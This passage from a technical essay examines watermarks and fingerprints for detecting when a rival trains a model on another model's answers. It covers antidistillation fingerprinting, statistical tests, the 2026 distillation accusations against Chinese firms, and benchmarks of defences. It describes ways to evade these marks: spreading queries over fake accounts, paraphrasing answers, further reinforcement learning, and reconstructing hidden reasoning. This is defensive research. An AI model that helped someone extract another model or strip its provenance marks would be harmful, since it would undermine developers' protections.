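These tiny p-values are valid only if the evidence is counted correctly. If a student repeats a phrase a thousand times, its green tokens should count only once. Green tokens that the student copies from a marked prompt should not count at all. Without a correction for both effects, the query-only test gave an average p below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on marked text. With the correction, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such a model.

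A correct match still shows only that the student trained on marked text, not how its developer got that text. Sander and colleagues point out that a developer can train on marked text by accident, for example when people paid to write training examples use a chatbot to write them.

### Choosing tokens that a student will learn

The plain green-list watermark boosts every green token equally, whether or not a student would learn much from it. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) instead sets the boost according to what a student would learn. It adapts *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), a defence that favours tokens that should make a student worse at some task. In the settings examined in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), that defence lowered the student's accuracy on maths problems by about 40%, but it also lowered the teacher's by 20%. *Antidistillation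 Fingerprinting* keeps the method but changes its target, so that the student learns to write green tokens.

The owner cannot know which student a thief will train, so the method uses a small public model, the proxy, in its place. At a given point in the text, let q_t be the probability that the proxy gives to token t, and let S be the green list. The probability that the proxy writes a green token is

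L = Σ_{t∈S} q_t

The owner wants training to raise L. A model that trains on a text where the next token is t moves its weights θ a small step in the direction that raises log q_t. To a first approximation, that step changes L in proportion to

Δ_t = ⟨∇_θ log q_t, ∇_θ L⟩

Each ∇ term is a list of slopes, one for each weight. The angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the products. If Δ_t is positive, learning t also makes the student more likely to produce green tokens, so the teacher should write t more often.

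Computing Δ_t directly would take a separate backward pass through the proxy for every token in the vocabulary, at every step of every answer. Xu and colleagues avoid this by working with the proxy's raw scores z, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. Raising the score of token i slightly changes the probability of token t at the rate

∂q_t/∂z_i = q_t (1[t = i] − q_i)

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The token's own probability rises and all the others fall. Adding up these rates over the green tokens gives the effect on L, which we can call r_i:

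r_i = ∂L/∂z_i = q_i (1[i ∈ S] − L)

Training changes the weights, however, not the scores directly, and a change in the weights that raises one token's score usually shifts others too. A matrix K records how strongly each pair of scores moves together. With e_t for a list that has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, the exact expression is

Δ_t = (e_t − q)ᵀ K r

Xu and colleagues then approximate K by a multiple of the identity matrix, which treats the scores as moving independently and equally easily. They prove that this is exact if the proxy's final layer is the only part that can be trained. The expression becomes proportional to r_t − Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ. The sum is the same for every t, and adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities, so they drop it. What remains is

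Δ_t = q_t (1[t ∈ S] − L)

The service adds λΔ_t to the teacher's score for each candidate token before choosing one, and λ sets the strength of the fingerprint. According to Xu and colleagues' conference slides, the method needs only one additional forward pass through the proxy per token.

A small example shows the difference from the plain watermark. Suppose the proxy assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.6 (green), 0.3 (red) and 0.1 (green). Then L is 0.7, and the values of Δ are 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21, and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If the teacher starts with the same probabilities and λ is 10, the probabilities change as follows. The last column shows a plain watermark strong enough to give green tokens the same total probability.

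| Token | Original probability | Δ | With antidistillation, λ = 10 | With the plain watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, green | 60% | 0.18 | 95% | 85% |
| Second, red | 30% | −0.21 | 1% | 1% |
| Third, green | 10% | 0.03 | 4% | 14% |

Both marks produce a green token 99% of the time. The plain mark also makes the unlikely third token more common, while the new mark makes it rarer, so the text should read better. Hwang and colleagues used the same principle in their near-tie restriction for marks in a model's weights.

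The formula also has little effect when the proxy is sure of a token, such as a digit in a sum. If the proxy gives 99% to a red token and 1% to a green one, their values of Δ differ by only about 0.02. With λ = 64, the green token's probability rises from 1% to about 3.5%. A plain bias of 5 would raise it to 60%, so the model would usually write the wrong digit. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the teacher had about the same accuracy at these two strengths.

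### The test and its p-value

To test a suspect model, Xu and colleagues generate new teacher answers to the same prompts and cut them off at many points to create contexts. They use a window of two tokens and keep only one context for each pair of final tokens, so that every context has its own green list. If the suspect's weights are public, they compute the probability that its next token is green after each context. Otherwise, they sample one token from the suspect per context and count the green ones. Both methods give an average green rate g.

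Half the vocabulary is green in their experiments, so a model whose training had nothing to do with the key should have a green rate close to 0.5. For a higher rate measured on n contexts, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values can stray from its expected value, gives

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

Suppose the suspect has a green rate of 0.52. With 1,000 contexts, the exponent is −2 × 1,000 × 0.0004 = −0.8, and p is about 0.45, which is no evidence. With 10,000 contexts, the exponent is −8, and p is about 0.0003. At a green rate of 0.51, the owner would need 40,000 contexts to reach the same p, because halving the excess over 0.5 quadruples the number of contexts needed. The formula is conservative. For 10,000 sampled tokens at a green rate of 0.52, a normal approximation gives a p-value about ten times smaller.

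This test avoids the false matches that come from shared training data and shared mistakes, because an independent model cannot learn to prefer tokens picked by a secret key unless its training data contains marked text. As with trigger sets, the owner should register the key in advance.

Xu and colleagues checked the guarantee on 100 students trained on the teacher's unmarked answers. At every p-value threshold they chose, the share of these students below it was no higher than the threshold.

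### Three tasks

The experiments cover grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), open-ended conversation (OASST1) and short programming exercises (MBPP). For the first two, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student was either the same model as the proxy or, to test what happens when the owner guesses the thief's model wrong, Llama-3.2-3B. For the programming exercises, the teacher and proxy were both Qwen coding models.

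Any watermark of this type becomes easier to detect when its owner makes it stronger, so the comparison has to account for quality. Xu and colleagues varied the strength of both marks and compared the p-values at equal quality. On the maths problems, at the same teacher accuracy, their method reached a p-value of 0.01 and the plain watermark 0.09. Their method also did better on conversation, where they measured quality by how probable the answers were under the unmarked teacher, and on programming, where they measured it by how many programs passed their tests.

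A p-value of 0.01 is a clear improvement but weak evidence for an accusation. An owner who tested 990 innocent models at that threshold could flag up to about ten of them.

The advantage also shrinks when the owner has the student's exact training text, because both marks are then easy to find. In that case, the new method did about as well as the plain one on maths when the proxy and the student were different models.

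A test with 100 marked and 100 unmarked students gives a better idea of how often detection would work. In the hardest setting, the owner could only query a Llama student and did not know its training text. The new method identified 55% of the marked students without flagging any unmarked ones, while the plain watermark identified 24%. Zero false matches among 100 models is compatible with a true false-match rate of up to about 3%. The teacher scored 67% on the maths problems with the new mark and 66% with the plain one.

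Training on marked answers reduced the student's accuracy only slightly when the student was the same model as the proxy. Xu and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a thief is less likely to notice the mark. But the thief still gets a good student, so the method helps to prove distillation without making distillation less useful. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to watermarks in general.

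### The cost in accuracy

The teacher's accuracy of 67% in that test was already well below normal. Xu and colleagues print sample answers for three strengths of the mark, at which the teacher solved about 80%, 60% and 40% of the maths problems. Accuracy falls as the mark gets stronger, so the unmarked teacher should solve at least about 80%, which means the new mark lowered accuracy by at least about 13 percentage points. In two further experiments, on partly marked training data and on different ways of fine-tuning, accuracy was 52% with the new mark and 47% with the plain one, losses of at least about 28 and 33 points.

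One sample problem that illustrates these losses asks what percentage of the flowers are not roses in a garden with 25 roses, 40 tulips and 35 daisies. The correct answer is 75%. At the strongest setting, the teacher with the new mark answered 28.63%, and the one with the plain mark answered 95%.

No provider could sell a model that loses this much performance to ordinary customers. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, judge that even a 10% relative loss in the teacher's performance would probably rule out a defence. The drop from 80% to 67% is a relative loss of 16%, and the drop to 52% is a relative loss of 35%. Weaker marks reduce performance less, but they need more contexts to detect.

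Even the strong mark does not guarantee detection. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned students in five ways, ten times each, with teacher accuracy at 52% and 47%. The table gives the geometric mean of the p-values over ten runs for students that the owner could only query. LoRA, a common method, trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

| How the student was trained | New mark | Plain watermark |
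|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one pass through the data | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| LoRA on a model stored at 8 bits | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| LoRA on a model stored at 4 bits | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| All weights, one pass | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| All weights, three passes | 0.0003 | 0.20 |

The new mark was easier to detect in every row, although the values varied a lot between runs. A student trained for one pass over the answers, with all its weights updated, would usually escape detection at any reasonable threshold. Three passes made the mark much easier to detect, which fits the finding of Sander and colleagues that detection improves as the student fits its training text more closely. A thief who trains a student to learn as much as possible from the answers may therefore also make the mark easier to detect.

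### Training data that is only partly marked

Because the mark lowers the quality of answers, Xu and colleagues expect providers to turn it on only for accounts they suspect of distillation. Other customers would get normal answers, but a customer suspected by mistake would get noticeably worse ones.

This plan relies on the provider detecting the distiller in time. Diao and colleagues describe distillers who spread their queries over hundreds of accounts that each behave like an ordinary customer. If the provider suspects only some of these accounts, the student trains on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. The distiller may also train it on answers from other companies' models, as developers often do.

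To simulate this, Xu and colleagues varied the marked share of the maths answers from 0% to 100%, using the mark strengths that left the teacher at 52% and 47% accuracy. Both marks became harder to detect as the share fell. The new mark gave a stronger signal at most shares, but neither gave much of a signal when very little of the data was marked.

The formula for p shows why a mixture is so damaging. For simplicity, suppose the excess of green tokens is proportional to the marked share and a fully marked student has a green rate of 0.52.

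| Marked share of the training data | Green rate | p with 10,000 contexts | Contexts needed for p = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.520 | 0.0003 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 0.510 | 0.14 | 40,000 |
| 10% | 0.502 | 0.92 | 1,000,000 |

It would be hard to send a million contexts to a rival's service without being noticed. If the rival publishes the weights, the owner can run the test privately, and one pass through the model evaluates many contexts at once.

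Sander and colleagues detected much smaller shares of marked training text, down to 5% with access to the weights, but under easier conditions. Their student trained on about 14 million tokens in three passes. In the maths experiment by Xu and colleagues, the main student made one pass over 7,473 answers of at most 512 tokens each, less than 4 million tokens in total.

Keeping records can make up for some of the dilution. When Xu and colleagues tested the student on its own training text, both marks remained detectable at much lower shares of marked data. An owner who saves the answers sent to suspicious accounts can run this stronger test if one of those accounts turns out to belong to the thief.

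### Stolen weights, reworded answers and further training

The service adds the fingerprint as it samples each token, so the teacher's weights don't contain it. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the fingerprint, or use it to generate training data for a student that doesn't carry the fingerprint.

Antidistillation fingerprinting can catch a thief who has only query access but fails against one who has the weights, whereas many classifier fingerprints recognise modified copies but miss extracted ones. An owner worried about both kinds of theft would need a second mark, such as one distilled into the weights.

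A thief with query access can also try to remove the mark from the answers before training on them, for example by having another model reword them. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Sander and colleagues tested students trained on reworded answers, though Sander and colleagues mention rewording as a possible way to remove the traces.

Rewording would probably work at least partly. With a window of two, a token counts as evidence only if it and the two tokens before it are unchanged. If a thief replaced 20% of the tokens at random, about half of these three-token sequences would survive (0.8³ = 0.51). If half the tokens changed, only one in eight would. A thorough rewording could leave almost none of the fingerprint for the student to learn, although it would cost the thief money and might introduce mistakes.

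Further training on unmarked text is another way to try to remove the mark, with mixed results. Gu and colleagues found that it removed the watermark from a model trained to write marked text. Sander and colleagues took a student with 10% marked training data and fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still very strong evidence. Gu and colleagues looked for the mark in individual passages, while Sander and colleagues had the student's weights and pooled its predictions over a large amount of text, which can reveal a preference too slight to show in any one passage.

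Neither group tested reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers to a problem and learns from the correct ones. Javaheri and colleagues argue that a capable distiller would use it after distillation, and they list the fingerprint by Xu and colleagues among the methods that were tested only immediately after distillation. In their own experiments, students distilled from answers altered by antidistillation sampling recovered almost all their lost accuracy through reinforcement learning, except when the alteration was so strong that it ruined the teacher. That result concerns the student's capability, not whether it keeps a watermark. Reinforcement learning trains a student on its own text, which would contain the inherited preference for green tokens, so the mark might survive this better than training on human text. It might also fade as the student's reasoning changes. An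 owner who wants to rely on the fingerprint would have to test this, because a rival's finished model will usually have gone through such training.

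## The distillation campaigns reported in 2026

In the experiments described so far, researchers usually copied one source model at a time. In 2026, American developers and government agencies accused Chinese companies of copying many models at once with millions of queries. According to the policy site Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and harvested its models' answers. Anthropic published a more detailed accusation the same month.

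### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers.

| Company | Exchanges | What the prompts sought | Evidence for the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request metadata that led to specific researchers |
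| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step tasks with tools, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that matched the company's public product plans |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers who run large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the extraction queries with requests from unrelated customers. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 per account, so a single account may not have looked unusual. Anthropic says it looks for variations of one prompt that arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts.

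MiniMax's alleged campaign was still running when Anthropic found it, and MiniMax had not yet released the model the campaign was meant to improve. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to US senators. It attributed nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, made through 25,000 fake accounts, to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory (reported in Constantin 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). That is about 1,160 exchanges per account, or 14 a day over twelve weeks, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

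### The September advisory

On 8 September, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale distillation. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier and involved billions of tokens. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, and they call distillation the core of these companies' AI development. The table shows how many source models the advisory lists for each company. The entry for Z.AI is based on Stan's summary, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

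| Company | Period | Source models listed | Developers of the source models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | 18 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | 4 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | 6 | Anthropic, Google |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 9 | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Anthropic, OpenAI |

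Some of the dates conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek used its twelve source models to train R1 and V3, and they date R1 to early 2025. But the twelve include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The list probably covers later versions of DeepSeek's models, so it does not show how the company built the original R1.

The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic published the system card for Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That leaves at most about six weeks, which is enough for a late round of fine-tuning but hardly enough to train a model of K3's size from scratch. OpenAI publishes the weights of GPT-oss-20b, one of the 18 models on Moonshot's list, so generating text with it requires no account.

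### What the attributions rest on

To support its attributions, Anthropic cites IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure, and in some cases reports from other companies that saw the same actors on their own platforms. It did not use a model fingerprint. The "behavioral fingerprinting" it mentions means recognising patterns in incoming queries, not testing a suspect model.

The agencies' entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list source models and the skills each company wanted, but they don't explain how the agencies know this or mention any test of a finished model. Their descriptions of how the companies bought subscriptions in bulk and switched routes when blocked sound more like intelligence about business operations than experimental results.

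Account records can show who sent the queries, sometimes down to an individual researcher, but not what happened to the answers. A company could collect a million answers and use them only to compare its own model with Claude. The type of prompt is some evidence of training, since few customers need Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer they already have. A fingerprint match would be more direct evidence that the answers were used to train a particular model.

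Records may also become less useful as evidence. Request metadata was part of Anthropic's case against all three companies, but according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some of the intermediaries automatically obscure information about their users.

Outsiders have had little evidence to check. Anthropic's post describes its evidence but does not include the logs. The advisory is a second accusation rather than an independent audit, because the agencies belong to the government of the country whose companies complained, and some of their evidence may come from those companies. Javaheri and colleagues, who study distillation attacks at Oxford and Tübingen, find it plausible that the attackers used methods like their own, but stress that little information is public.

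### The replies

None of the three companies Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when the news site TechInformed reported the story. In June, Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) noted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". DeepSeek had rebutted an earlier accusation in 2025, according to Javaheri and colleagues.

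In July, the Chinese embassy in Washington called a White House official's comments about Moonshot "entirely unfounded", the technology site Noqta reported. China's commerce ministry then denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

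After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the specific reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. Its spokesperson, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes US groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models.

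These replies mostly dispute the accusers' name for the practice and whether it is wrong. They don't address the accounts, the resellers or the metadata. The point about American companies has some support, since Fortune (2026) reported that one of them, Thinking Machines, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

### How the campaigns differ from the experiments

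The scale of the campaigns should help a model owner who marks the model's answers, because a student trained on more marked text has more chances to learn the mark. The smallest campaign Anthropic reported, DeepSeek's, involved 150,000 exchanges, about twenty times the number of answers in the main maths experiment on antidistillation fingerprinting.

But the owner of one source model marks only part of the training data. DeepSeek's list includes five models from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, two from Google and one from xAI. If each model supplied an equal share of the text and DeepSeek used nothing else, Anthropic's mark would be in a third of the data and xAI's in a twelfth. The number of contexts needed grows with the square of the dilution, so Anthropic would need 9 times as many as for a fully marked student, and xAI 144 times as many.

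Developers could avoid some of this dilution by sharing a secret key, so that their marks add up. They would also need to divide text into tokens in the same way. A match would show only that a student had learned from one of them.

An owner can compensate with a larger test when the suspect's weights are public. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, as Noqta notes, so Anthropic could run a million contexts through it without Moonshot's cooperation. Such a test works only if Claude's answers carried a mark, and the February post doesn't mention one. A passive test like DistillTrace needs no mark, but it identified only a third of the students in its own experiments.

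Some of the alleged copying would not transfer a mark. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The student model then trains on its own text and learns from Claude only which attempts were good. Grades don't carry the word preferences that make up a text watermark, so the student would not pick up the watermark. It is debatable whether such a student counts as a surrogate, since it was trained with the source model's answers but not to reproduce them.

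The attackers may also look for marks. The agencies describe "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures", whereas many laboratory attackers train on whatever they receive. The agencies still advise developers to subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. This defends against copying but does not identify a copy, although a developer could put a fingerprint into the same altered responses.

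### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues tested whether a distiller gains anything by continuing with reinforcement learning. They trained small models on maths problems with distillation alone, with reinforcement learning alone, and with distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives the average accuracy on three sets of maths problems.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
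|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |

Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best every time, by 6 to 7 points for Llama and Gemma but by about 1 point or less for the Qwen models. Javaheri and colleagues attribute the benefit to how each method changes the student's range of answers. Distillation teaches the student to give some probability to everything the teacher might write, so it can solve more problems when given many attempts. Reinforcement learning then concentrates the probability on the attempts that work.

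They used this sequence to test antidistillation sampling, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student. They altered the teacher's answers at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three hurt the student after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two weaker settings nearly matched a student trained on unaltered answers, and only the strongest setting did lasting damage.

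The result is less striking than it seems because distillation added little to this student's score. The same student reached 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when distillation came first, so a defence that made the stolen answers worthless would have lowered its score by only 1.3 points. The experiment would be more informative with Llama, where distillation added about six points.

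Their second experiment matters more for fingerprints. Commercial services usually hide a model's full reasoning and return a summary with the final answer. Javaheri and colleagues gave the summaries and answers to a weak model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote out a plausible full version of the reasoning, and they trained the student on that. With an open teacher, whose real reasoning they could use for comparison, the reconstructed version was worse after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the gap had essentially closed on the two harder sets of problems. They got similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. (For Gemini Flash 3.6 they had no full reasoning to compare with.)

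A student trained this way learns mostly from text the teacher never wrote. For the commercial models, the weak model first rephrased the summaries and answers into a common style. Any preference for green tokens seems unlikely to survive both rewrites.

Javaheri and colleagues tested only defences meant to prevent copying, not fingerprints, so their results should not carry over directly to fingerprints. Antidistillation sampling makes the student less accurate, and reinforcement learning repairs that damage because it rewards correct answers. A fingerprint based on the choice between two equally good words doesn't affect correctness, so the reward doesn't favour removing it. If a fingerprint makes the student write wrong digits, reinforcement learning should remove that part of it. The effect on either kind of fingerprint in a large commercial model is uncertain, because the students that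 went through both distillation and reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters and all the tests used maths.

### Two benchmarks of defences

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, an October 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, covers ten defences, including fingerprints. Three are meant to detect suspicious queries, and three, including antidistillation sampling, are meant to make the answers less useful for training. The other four test whether a finished model learned from the source model: antidistillation fingerprinting, the radioactivity test of Sander and colleagues, GINSEW, and DuFFin.

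Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B students on a Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct teacher's answers to 1,000 queries. They used three extraction methods, each once with marked answers and once with unmarked ones. The table gives p-values for two of the fingerprints, so small numbers indicate a mark.

| Extraction method | Antidistillation fingerprint, unmarked answers | Antidistillation fingerprint, marked answers | Radioactivity test, unmarked answers | Radioactivity test, marked answers |
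|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the answers | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Generated questions with follow-ups | 0.92 | 0.88 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Training to prefer the teacher's answer to the student's own | 1 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |

Neither fingerprint reliably separated the marked students from the unmarked ones. The radioactivity test gave a p-value of about 3 in 100 million for a student that had never seen marked text. An owner who relied on that p-value would be nearly certain, wrongly, that the student had trained on marked text, so the p-value cannot have been valid. Sander and colleagues had found similar errors when a test counts repeated text as new evidence, but the benchmark does not establish whether repetition caused this one.

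GINSEW hides a signal of a secret frequency in word probabilities and later looks for that frequency. Liu and colleagues describe its separation as clearest for the student trained on generated questions, but its signal-to-noise scores were all around 10⁻²⁰ or smaller, which is effectively zero.

DuFFin leaves the answers unmarked and measures how often a suspect picks the same options as the source model on 508 multiple-choice questions. The three students agreed with the source on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models labelled unrelated agreed on 28% to 71%. The ROC AUC was 0.167, well below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The model with 71% agreement, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was a poor choice of unrelated model because it has the same developer as the source model and probably shares much of its training data, but excluding it would raise the ROC AUC only to 0.22.

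These results are weak evidence about campaigns with millions of exchanges. The students trained on at most 1.5 million tokens, compared with about 14 million in the experiments by Sander and colleagues. With plain fine-tuning, the student made one pass in batches of at least 32 answers, so its weights were updated at most about 31 times. By the benchmark's own measure, its answers were no more similar to the teacher's than unrelated text was, so it can't be expected to show the teacher's mark. Liu and colleagues varied the number of queries, up to 10,000, when testing the attacks, but not when testing the fingerprints.

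They also trained students on reworded answers, which earlier tests of text fingerprints had left out. The signal was already so weak without rewording that the experiment could not show whether rewording removes a mark, but it did measure how much rewording lowers the student's accuracy. For answers with the radioactivity watermark, the student's accuracy was 58.1% without rewording, 56.1% after paraphrasing and 48.6% after translation into French and back.

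*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) suggests that a better paraphraser reduces accuracy even less. It tested nine configurations of defences against copying and deliberately excluded watermarks. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned from 10,000 answers. The table gives accuracy on maths problems for the student and for the teacher's altered answers, which are what paying customers would see.

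| What the service returned | Student | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered answers | 67.8% | 78.4% |
| Heavily paraphrased answers | 69.4% | 72% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 60% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 68% |
| Final answers without the reasoning | 31.4% | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only measure that had a large effect, but it ruined the service for customers with maths questions and didn't reduce the student's ability to write code. Companies return summaries of the reasoning instead, and the reconstruction attack shows that a summary can be enough.

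Jiang had the service paraphrase its answers as a defence, but a thief can paraphrase stolen answers in the same way. The student learned maths just as well from the 10,000 answers after the 7-billion-parameter paraphraser had reworded them all. A thief who reworded stolen answers with a modern language model to remove a watermark would therefore lose little of their value for training. Jiang didn't test whether the watermark would survive this.

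### What a match would establish

A match on a text watermark doesn't show who requested the marked text, so an accused company could offer innocent explanations, such as having trained on public data. Jiang mentions Vicuna, an open model whose developers trained it on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. If OpenAI had watermarked ChatGPT's answers, Vicuna might have learned the watermark without its developers ever querying ChatGPT.

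A model could also pick up a mark through another model. Suppose Claude's answers carried a mark and Kimi K2.5 had learned it, as the accusations against Moonshot would suggest. Thinking Machines generated training data with Kimi, so its model Inkling might show traces of the mark. A match would correctly indicate that Inkling had learned indirectly from Claude, but it would be wrong to conclude that Thinking Machines had taken anything from Anthropic.

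The strength of the signal helps separate these cases. Public text would usually make up a small share of the training data and leave a weak signal, while a deliberate campaign might leave a strong one. A campaign that uses twelve source models dilutes each model's signal, which makes the cases harder to tell apart, and a more sensitive test will also find more accidental traces.

An owner could narrow the possibilities by giving each suspicious group of accounts its own key, so that a match would point to answers those accounts received. This might still identify only the reseller, since one network can serve a distiller and unrelated customers at the same time. The owner would still need account records to connect the reseller to a company, so a fingerprint would supplement the evidence Anthropic already uses.

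The legal significance of a fingerprint match depends on how the model was copied. Karim (2026) argues in *Stealing the mind of a machine* that distillation probably does not infringe copyright under traditional doctrine. Copyright protects works by human authors, and most copyright offices do not regard AI output as human-authored. Copyright also doesn't protect methods or functional behaviour, and a student model imitates its teacher's behaviour without copying files, code or weights.

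The owner has a better claim under its contract with customers. Anthropic and the agencies both say the campaigns violated terms of use, and Anthropic adds that the accounts were fraudulent. But terms of use generally bind only those who accept them, so they usually wouldn't bind a developer who found the answers on a public website.

Laws on trade secrets and computer intrusion apply more directly to stealing a model's weights than to distillation, because the thief copies a file that the owner kept secret. When the owner has published the weights, the legal question is usually whether the user broke the licence.

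If a fingerprint matches both modified copies and distilled students, a court cannot tell from a match which one the suspect model is. An owner who can inspect the suspect's weights could add a test that matches only modified copies. HuRef, for example, identified most modified copies but no distilled students, so a match on both tests would indicate that the weights were copied. A match on the fingerprint alone would suggest distillation, though not with certainty, since HuRef also misses some modified copies.
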